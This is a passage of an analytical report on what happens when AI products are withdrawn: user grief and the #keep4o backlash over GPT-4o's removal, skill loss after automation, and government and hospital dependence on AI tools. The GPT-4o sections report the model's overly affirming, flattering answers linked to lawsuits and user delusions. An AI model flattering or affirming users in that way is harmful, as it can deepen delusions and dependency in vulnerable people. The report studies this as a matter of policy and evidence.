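De Freitas and colleagues think people grieve because they believe the companion they knew is gone, even if the app still works. They tested this in two experiments by asking users of companion apps to imagine an update. The table gives the average mourning score, again out of 100.

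| Imagined update | Experiment | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | First (320 users) | 8.5 |
| Companion becomes cold | First | 50.6 |
| Companion becomes cold, but users can go back to the old version | First | 39.0 |
| No change | Second (302 users) | 13.9 |
| Companion understands language much better | Second | 21.4 |
| Companion can talk to thousands more people and love hundreds of them | Second | 40.0 |

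Better language skills alone raised mourning a little, even though participants agreed that the new version was more capable. The option to go back to the old version reduced mourning by less than a quarter, and a company that withdraws a model because it is dangerous can't offer that option. Participants were reacting to imagined updates, and reactions to real ones may be stronger or weaker.

Some GPT-4o users thought of their companion as inseparable from the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a user who had named their companion Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." By contrast, when the companion app Soulmate shut down, some of its users tried to recreate their companions on other services. This gives users a substitute of sorts, but those who think a persona can't be moved can only protest.

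*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) notes that grief for an AI companion is often ambiguous, because the companion may still be technically available after a change that its user experiences as a death. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) counts not only outright shutdowns as disruptions, but also changes to the underlying model, limits on chat time and the removal of romantic features.

Users may also be wrong about what changed. Many called GPT-4o's successors cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, disputes that they had lost empathy. Even if the paper is right, that may not help OpenAI, because users can miss a model's familiar manner even when its successor is equally empathetic.

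### GPT-4o is removed and restored, August 2025

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT with no notice. Old conversations opened in GPT-5. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, writes that one aim was to spare people from choosing between models.

Complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum. Around noon California time the next day, Sam Altman said that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that he called the sudden removal of models that people relied on in their work "a mistake". People on the free plan did not get GPT-4o back.

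GPT-5 also made a bad first impression. The part of ChatGPT that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer failed for much of the first day, and Altman said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Lai analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Only 381 accounts wrote these posts, so the percentages apply to a small, vocal group.

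Lai also found that posts complaining of lost choice used the language of rights more often than other posts did (27.7% compared with 14.9%). Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", the share was 51.6%. Mourning was about equally common whether or not a post complained of coercion. This suggests that giving users notice and a choice might reduce appeals to rights without doing much to ease grief. The study compares words within posts, so it can't show that taking away choice caused people to protest, although the #keep4o movement later cited it as proof of that.

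### GPT-4o is removed for good, February 2026

OpenAI first tried a step short of removing GPT-4o. In September 2025, it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Some users found this worse than an open withdrawal because they could no longer be sure which model was answering. In October, according to The Decoder, Altman promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults.

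On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, newer models had settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, and business customers could use it in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

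This time OpenAI kept to its date, even though the protest on X was larger. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the second removal. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each.

Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, 42% for access to the model and about 1% for compensation or similar redress. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-4o, and has so far checked only part of the results against other models and a human reader, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the exact shares.

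### How many people 0.1% is

OpenAI did not say how many people its 0.1% of daily users represented. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated about 100,000 by assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, which is too low. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users that month. Each of them used it on at least one day in seven, so it must have averaged at least about 129 million users a day, and it can't have averaged more than 900 million. OpenAI's 0.1% therefore means between about 130,000 and 900,000 people a day.

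The #keep4o movement objects that most ChatGPT users didn't pay and so could not have chosen GPT-4o. This is a fair criticism of counting its users as a percentage of all ChatGPT users, but daily use was low among subscribers too. ChatGPT had just over 50 million subscribers, so between 0.3% and 1.8% of them used GPT-4o on a given day. PiunikaWeb (2026) cites a report that 47% of paying users had subscribed mainly to get GPT-4o. That would be more than 20 million people, which is hard to believe if fewer than a million used it each day.

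A petition to keep GPT-4o had just over 13,000 signatures on 2 February, according to PiunikaWeb, and 21,900 shortly after the removal, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). Even if every signer was a daily user, signers would make up at most 17% of daily users, and possibly as little as 2%.

### The users' case and the company's

The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accuses OpenAI of breaking its promises. Altman had pledged plenty of notice, but the company gave 15 days. Users say they renewed subscriptions because of assurances that GPT-4o would stay. They point out that OpenAI marketed the model as a companion, and that Altman promoted it with a reference to *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. In their view, the company encouraged attachment while it was good for business and later treated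 it as a disorder.

They also describe practical losses. Some neurodivergent and disabled users say GPT-4o helped them organise their lives and deal with other people. In the movement's survey of 604 people, 79% of those who used it for accessibility said automatic switching between models had made it harder or impossible to use. One man told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. The survey can't show how common such benefits were, because the movement ran it and people chose whether to take part.

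OpenAI publicly cited GPT-4o's low use and better successors as reasons for removing it. Officials also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain and that they preferred to move people to safer models, according to The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Shortly before the removal, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had died by suicide, attempted it, had breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) counts eight lawsuits that blame GPT-4o's overly affirming answers. These are allegations, but a support group for people harmed by chatbots has also collected about 300 cases of delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o.

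The users have the better argument about notice. OpenAI gave them fifteen days, far less than the six months it normally promises developers, and its announcement described no emergency. One replacement was also short-lived. OpenAI had named GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as the models that now offered more warmth, but it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Anyone who switched to GPT-5.1 on GPT-4o's last day could use it for only 26 days.

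OpenAI's case for withdrawing GPT-4o is stronger than the case for keeping it. Some people probably benefited from the model, but its agreeable manner seems to have been both what they valued and what harmed others, so OpenAI could not remove the danger without reducing the appeal. Newer models had extra safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship some users wanted to keep, so these models were bound to be poor substitutes for them.

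As a compromise, the movement asked OpenAI to release the model's weights, which would also have made any later withdrawal impossible. A separate petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), makes the same request and cites Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of its old models. Preserving weights keeps the developer in control, but releasing them would let anyone run GPT-4o without safeguards.

### Whether a backlash can block a safety withdrawal

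| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Successor | GPT-5, which malfunctioned on its first day | GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth |
| People affected | GPT-4o was the default for most of 700 million weekly users | About 130,000 to 900,000 daily users |
| Legal risk | Press reports of delusions among users | 13 lawsuits consolidated in California |
| Outcome | Paying users had it back within five days | OpenAI kept to its date |

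All four conditions gave OpenAI more reason to go through with the removal in February, so two cases aren't enough to tell which mattered most. The number of posts clearly didn't decide the outcome, since the larger protest failed. The risk of losing revenue is a more likely explanation. In August, OpenAI didn't know how many subscribers might leave. By January, it could see that very few subscribers who could choose GPT-4o still used it on a given day.

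The August reversal is weak evidence that users can block a safety withdrawal, because OpenAI presented the removal as a simplification of its product. But days earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The backlash kept the model in use for another six months despite this problem, and OpenAI had to manage the risk in the meantime by switching models during sensitive conversations. Backlash seems more likely to delay a safety withdrawal than to block it permanently.

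Replika is closer to a real safety case, since a regulator's concern about minors prompted the change, and users still got part of it reversed. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for anyone who paid, but Luka restored the old version of Replika only for people who had joined before a fixed date. Luka's approach can be a reasonable way to phase out a product that mainly endangers its own users, because nobody new can join the group and it shrinks over time. It would not work for a model that gives out instructions for making a pathogen, since a single remaining user could harm everyone else.

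The protest would probably also be weaker if a model were withdrawn because it endangered the public. GPT-4o's defenders defended the trait its critics blamed, but few people would defend a model's ability to help make a weapon. Even Platformer, which argues that users deserve several months' notice, makes an exception for catastrophic risk.

The most attached users would still lose a companion overnight. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, but they had volunteered and mostly used ChatGPT for practical purposes. Someone who relies on a chatbot to get through a crisis may react very differently. After Replika's update, the forum's moderators posted the hotline links. A company could prepare such help in advance, along with a plain explanation of why it had to withdraw the model, in every language its users speak.

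## Staff and skills that are gone when automation is rolled back

After withdrawing an AI product, an organisation can rebuild some lost staff and skills much faster than others. Employees who are out of practice probably need weeks to regain their skills. Replacing people who have left, and knowledge that nobody wrote down, takes months. If AI has been doing the simple tasks that beginners learn from, the organisation may find too few experts to hire, and training new ones takes years.

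### Ironies of Automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator watched, ready to take over if something went wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily remember what they use often. Operators take over only when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at the time when they have had the least practice.

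People who take over from automation also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who inherits 300 open insurance claims from an AI agent would need time to find out what the agent had promised each customer.

An office that loses its AI usually has more time to react than the operator of a failing reactor, since a tax return can wait a week. But the office's staff may have to do all the model's work for months, whereas the operator Bainbridge describes had to cope only until the computer was working again.

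Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Likewise, most people who now use AI at work, including most of METR's developers, learned their jobs without it. Studies of today's experienced workers will therefore probably make withdrawal look easier than it will be once those workers retire.

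### Endoscopists after three months with AI

The main evidence that experienced professionals lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the colon for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres used it only on certain days, chosen at random, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

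The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were busier and more tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, slightly below the rate before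 it was introduced. That fits Osmani's explanation, although the difference was not statistically significant.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises other published objections. The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which is hard to explain if they had lost skill.

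Three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to lose an ability, and these doctors were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. Osmani thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Perhaps they had begun to expect the markers on the screen and searched less carefully without them. A habit like that might disappear within days or weeks after the AI is withdrawn. The study ended with the AI still in use, so it has no data on recovery time.

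A longer study in Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed one centre for three years, with AI installed in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, adenoma detection without AI did not decline over that period. It improved among doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was installed.

The Japanese results also raise doubts about how much patients would lose if a hospital withdrew the AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter responding to the study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and suggests that the system may distract doctors with trivial growths.

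AI seems to help doctors find more adenomas overall. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received an AI system and fell slightly at the others. A hospital that gave up the system would probably lose that gain even if its doctors had lost no skill.

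*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. That study is disputed and covered only 19 doctors, which is too little evidence to conclude that experienced staff will be unable to take over from the AI.

### People who learn a task with AI

Beginners may never acquire the skills they would need if AI were withdrawn. The evidence about them is stronger because it comes from randomised trials.

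Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required a Python library (a package of ready-made code) none of them had used. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and Anthropic reports that the gap was widest on debugging, the skill engineers would most need if they had to take over faulty AI-written code. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

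The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Those who let it do most of the writing or debugging averaged under 40% on the quiz, while those who asked for explanations or worked to understand its code averaged 65% or more. But participants chose their own approach, and the more curious ones might have scored well however they used it.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, later published in PNAS) describes a larger experiment with school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. Students given an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher on practice problems than students who never had it, but 17% lower when they then took an exam without it.

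A second group used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of solutions. Fan (2026) reports in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of such trials, that this group did 127% better during practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam.

People can also do worse without AI after using it for only a few minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In one, 585 participants worked through fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5, and then did three more without help. Those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. People who had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%.

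The participants would not have forgotten how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. They earned the same however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to keep trying once the help was gone. An employee whose job depended on the result would probably try harder. Still, the finding suggests that people could perform worse in the first days after a withdrawal than expected from their skills.

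Other trials have found benefits. In a trial of 211 students (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), access to AI raised scores on tests taken without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. But students who had used AI to generate text lost their gains in essay quality when they had to write without it. Lira (2025) found that practising writing with AI improved people's unaided writing a day later.

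Fan concludes that the results depend on how AI helps, and perhaps on how much of the thinking people still do themselves. Fan also considers the trials too small and specific to show whether AI is eroding skills across the population. Employers can probably judge how staff would cope without AI better from how they use it than from how often they use it. Someone who reads every contract clause before asking a chatbot to check it may stay in practice, while a colleague who has it draft a whole contract once a week may never learn to draft one.

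### Two companies that reversed course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

Klarna kept its AI assistant running, so it could add people gradually instead of replacing 700 agents at once. Most of its agents had worked for outside contractors, which can move trained staff between clients faster than a company can build its own department. The fifteen months between the two announcements show how long a company can take to change its mind, but not how long rehiring takes.

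Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts much sooner. In July 2025, it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank apologised and let the 45 people keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave. It could do this within weeks because it was cancelling redundancies, whereas a year later many of the same people would have been working elsewhere.

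Both companies also chose when to reverse, and their AI systems kept working during the change. A company that loses a model because of a dangerous flaw has to start recruiting on the day the work stops.

Experienced staff also take undocumented knowledge with them. A support agent who has handled refunds for ten years may know that one courier always reports parcels as delivered a day early, and that a particular kind of complaint usually means a billing error. A company that has automated the work may have more of this knowledge in writing than before, because its engineers had to put the rules into prompts. Those prompts could serve as a rough manual for new staff, but they would leave out anything the engineers never learned from the previous staff and any case the model handled sensibly without instructions.

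### Fewer jobs for beginners

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. This gap has widened steadily since they first reported it in August 2025, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

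The 19% is a relative gap and doesn't mean that one in five young workers lost a job. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, a gap of this size would mean a fall of about 11% in the exposed ones.

It is less certain that AI caused the gap. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so any effect that began earlier needs another explanation.

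Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it detected no fall in total employment. In Canada, employers also hired fewer young people for jobs that AI hardly affects. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but it is unclear by how much.

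Even a large fall in hiring beginners takes years to cause a shortage of experts. Suppose a profession has 30,000 members who each work for 30 years, so it needs 1,000 beginners a year. If employers hired 19% fewer beginners for five years, the profession would be missing 950 people, or about 3% of its members, and most of them would still have been fairly junior. If employers stopped hiring beginners for five years, it would be missing 5,000 people, or about 17%.

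If AI were withdrawn in the next year or two, employers could still rely on nearly all the experts who worked before it. SIEPR's account of the payroll data shows that the number of older customer service workers has stayed fairly stable or grown since ChatGPT's launch. The loss of junior workers would matter more in the 2030s, when they would have been replacing retirees. Employers couldn't fix that shortage quickly, because someone who starts training after a withdrawal needs as long to become an expert as anyone did before.

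### How long rebuilding takes

Recovery times after AI is taken away are still largely unmeasured. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes studying them by introducing an AI checking tool to different teams at different times, in random order, and later taking it away for controlled tests of how many errors each team can catch alone. Until someone runs such a study, the times in this table are estimates.

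| Loss | How to restore it | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Experienced staff do the task daily, with colleagues checking their work | Two to six weeks |
| Staff for routine work | Recruit, wait for people to leave their old jobs, train them | Four to six months |
| Staff for specialised work | The same, from a smaller pool of candidates | Six to 12 months |
| Experts in an occupation | Train beginners and supervise their early work | Three to ten years |

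Skills lost through lack of practice are the easiest to restore. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls the remedy for this deskilling straightforward in principle, because people only have to resume the practice that AI displaced. The loss is also relatively easy to detect, because people do worse on tests they used to pass.

Replacing staff takes longer than recruiting them, because the few people who still know the work have to train the new ones. A company that once had 50 people answering customers might now have ten, with AI doing the rest. If it lost the AI, it would need to recruit 40 people, which might take eight weeks. Five of its experienced staff would then stop answering customers to train 20 recruits for four weeks, then the other 20 for another four. After training, recruits would work at half speed for eight weeks.

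| Weeks after the AI stops | Share of normal work the company can do |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 20% |
| 9 to 12 | 10% |
| 13 to 16 | 30% |
| 17 to 20 | 60% |
| 21 to 24 | 80% |
| From week 25 | 100% |

Service is worst in the third month, when half the experienced staff are training recruits. By the end of week 24, the company has a backlog of about 15 weeks of normal work. If it had kept 25 people instead of ten, and seven of them had trained all the recruits together, the backlog would have been under nine weeks.

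Eight weeks' notice would also cut the backlog to about nine weeks, because the AI would keep working while the company recruited, though not while it trained the new staff. If other companies had lost the same AI, they would be looking for the same people, and recruiting could take much longer than eight weeks.

### Whether another AI can take over

Lost skills may not matter if a company can move the work to another model. Few people worry that accountants have become slow at long division, since nobody expects every calculator to stop working. If the imaginary company could switch to a rival model in a week, spending six months rebuilding a department of 50 would be foolish.

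This reply holds when one model is withdrawn and a sound substitute exists. It fails if the substitutes share the withdrawn model's flaw or a government withdraws the capability altogether, which is when the company would most need people. A company can't tell in advance which kind of withdrawal it will face.

Someone also has to judge whether the new model does the job properly. Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983, when plants asked operators to check computers installed because they made better decisions than people. She thought an operator could judge only whether the computer's decisions were broadly acceptable. A company choosing a replacement model needs someone who can judge at least that. Another AI could grade the new model's test answers, but if nobody at the company understands the work, mistakes that both models make may go unnoticed until customers complain.

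A company that can switch to another AI model can keep far fewer skilled people, but it should still keep some. For routine customer service, a few people who can do the work well enough to test a replacement model may be enough. Where an interruption would endanger lives, an employer has reason to keep enough staff to continue the most urgent work without any AI.

Keeping those people in practice need not reduce output much. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator. If AI lets an employee do 25% more work, a day without it lowers that day's output by a fifth. One such day in a month of 21 working days would lower the month's output by about 1%. The case for these drills gets stronger as AI gets more reliable, because staff have fewer real failures to practise on.

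## AI in civilian government and healthcare

A company that loses an AI product can leave letters unanswered for a few months, but a benefits office has to keep paying people and an emergency department has to keep treating them. Government agencies and hospitals have both adopted AI quickly since 2023. So far they use it mostly for paperwork that staff still know how to do themselves, though some hospitals have begun to put the time and money it saves to other uses.

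### What the federal inventories count

US civilian agencies must report their uses of AI to the White House budget office every year. They listed more than 3,600 for 2025, five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Brookings puts the rise since 2024 at 69%, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105%, because they start from different 2024 totals. Government Executive counts 1,757 uses that year, but PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives 2,133, which fits Brookings' percentage. Brookings thinks clearer reporting rules explain some of the growth.

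Many of the projects counted have hardly begun. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 had reached at least a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that 188 of the Justice Department's 315 entries were active. The counts also give a chatbot with thousands of users the same weight as a trial at a single NASA centre.

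The "high-impact" label is a better guide to dependence. Agencies must give it to any AI that serves as the principal basis for an important decision or action, and they gave it to 445 uses in 2025. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of these, including a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for its call centres. High-impact uses would probably be the hardest to stop, but Brookings found that more than 85% of those already in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks.

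### What civilian agencies did when they lost Claude

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other federal agencies, made chatbots almost free. GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would supply Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Several other AI companies offered similar discounts, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. Low prices sped up adoption but also made it easy for an agency to offer its staff several rival products at once.

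On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because of a dispute over military use. The order required an immediate stop but allowed six months to phase out existing systems, and the General Services Administration ended its $1 deal with Anthropic, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026). Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026) reports that the Departments of State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services said they had stopped by the following Monday.

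| Agency | What it used Claude for | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding, by about 100 engineers | Moved them to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini |
| State | StateChat, an internal chatbot with thousands of users | Switched StateChat to GPT-4.1 within days |
| HHS | A staff chatbot, and a tool for reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Cut off the chatbot and began moving the FDA tool to Gemini |
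| Office of Personnel Management | An early trial | Stopped, and expected no effect on its work |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned | Said it would meet the six-month deadline |

Treasury said the move away from Claude had "proceeded easily". Most of this evidence comes from agency spokespeople, who had little reason to criticise a presidential order. But the speed is believable, because the agencies mainly used Claude for chat and coding and already had approved substitutes. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool* reports that HHS staff could still use ChatGPT and Gemini. An agency without a second approved product would have had to buy one and check its security before switching.

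Some staff got a worse tool. The training data for StateChat's new model ended in May 2024, about a year earlier than that of the Claude model it replaced, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). The FDA had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts, and one employee said in NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* that losing Claude would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts" and that Claude had no substitute for serious scientific work. This is one anonymous opinion, and the training was probably not wasted, since prompts mostly carry over to other models. But the employee may have been right that Gemini was worse at analysing long study reports.

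The FDA must be able to defend its decisions in court. In a guest column for Clinical Leader (2026), lawyers warned that if reviewers assess a drug partly with Claude and partly with Gemini, the official record could contain conflicting analyses, which a company might use to challenge the decision. An agency could avoid this by letting reviewers finish open cases with the old model, unless that model were dangerous.

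Agencies also had trouble working out where they used Claude. FedScoop found that about half of 20 agency inventories mentioned it, which was almost certainly an undercount. Treasury's inventory didn't mention it, despite the 100 engineers. Agencies may also have used Claude inside other companies' products without naming it. HHS asked its divisions to start by finding out what depended on Anthropic's technology. Nearly three weeks after the order, various agencies had received no formal guidance beyond the president's social media post, according to *‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026).

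A court paused the order on 26 March, and GSA put Claude back on its purchasing lists (GSA, 2026). Staff at HHS and elsewhere also got their old conversations back, according to TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion': Federal workers can access Claude AI again*. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that in August a judge permanently barred the government from enforcing the ban. Most civilian agencies were therefore without Claude for about a month, and they coped, but they had other chatbots throughout.

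### Government tools in the United Kingdom

The British government has built some of its own AI tools, under the name Humphrey. One of them, Consult, sorts the public's responses to policy proposals into themes. In 2025, officials tried it on a Scottish consultation with more than 2,000 responses and compared its results with their own. If Consult became unavailable, officials could go back to sorting responses themselves, which is slow but rarely urgent.

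The government has also tested Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into office software. About 20,000 civil servants tried it in late 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A smaller trial at the Department for Business and Trade did not find good evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

The National Health Service (NHS) planned to give Copilot to more than 500,000 staff by October 2026, after a trial with 30,000 workers, according to Digital Watch's *NHS England expands AI assistant rollout to more than 500,000 staff*. NHS England estimates that Copilot saves each person two working days a month. If that were true of everyone, the total would equal the work of about 48,000 full-time staff. Losing Copilot would be a nuisance if the NHS still had all its staff, but a serious problem if managers had cut posts to match the time saved.

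### AI that writes clinical notes

An AI scribe records a patient's visit, usually through the clinician's phone, and drafts a note for the medical record, which the clinician corrects and signs. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 28% of doctors used AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes, up from 21% in 2024. The share using AI for at least one task in their practice was 72%, up from 38% in 2023. The Association's headline figure of 81% also includes doctors who weren't sure which AI tools their practice had.

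Two randomised trials give the best evidence of what clinicians would lose if AI scribes were withdrawn. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), 238 doctors used Microsoft's DAX, its rival Nabla or no scribe for two months. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) gave a scribe to 66 clinicians at UW Health in Wisconsin in three randomly assigned waves. A larger study without random assignment, described in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 colleagues at five US health systems.

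| Study | Time saved on notes | How much clinicians used it |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | 9.5% with Nabla; no significant change with DAX | About 30% of visits with Nabla, 34% with DAX |
| Afshar and Baumann | About 20 minutes per eight-hour day | 71% of notes (median) |
| Mass General Brigham | 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled visits | 32% used it in more than half of visits |

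The time savings from AI scribes are modest, and clinicians may overestimate them. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, the heaviest users saved 13.6 minutes a day, or just over an hour in a five-day week, but most participants reported saving hours each week. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, rates the evidence of time savings as low certainty.

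Most clinicians could stop using AI scribes immediately. Doctors with DAX or Nabla still wrote about two-thirds of their notes without it, and 83% of the Wisconsin clinicians had typed their notes before the trial.

The share of Wisconsin clinicians with high work exhaustion was 56% before they had the AI scribe and 35% with it. Afshar and Baumann interviewed ten of them afterwards, and nearly all said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if UW Health took the scribe away. The sample was small and favourable, since all ten had used the scribe heavily. But a hospital short of doctors might hesitate to withdraw a scribe even if it could easily manage the extra typing.

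### Where hospitals have already spent the savings

UW Health used to pay people to listen to visits remotely and write the notes. Since it introduced the AI scribe, the number of clinicians with a human scribe has fallen from 250 to 35, and it now budgets $2 million less a year. If the AI stopped, up to 215 clinicians would have no scribe. They would lose more than the 20 minutes a day measured in the trial, because many of them weren't writing their own notes before the AI was introduced. To bring back human scribes, UW Health would have to restore the funding and wait for a contractor to recruit and train people.

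The NHS is counting on the time saved by AI scribes to see more patients. A trial led by Great Ormond Street Hospital produced a forecast of 9,259 extra emergency consultations a day across England, worth £658 million in capacity a year, according to Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows ‘transformative’ patient benefits*. The forecast is based on each clinician seeing one more patient per shift. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* says a pilot at St George's Hospital in London achieved this, with 47 minutes saved per shift.

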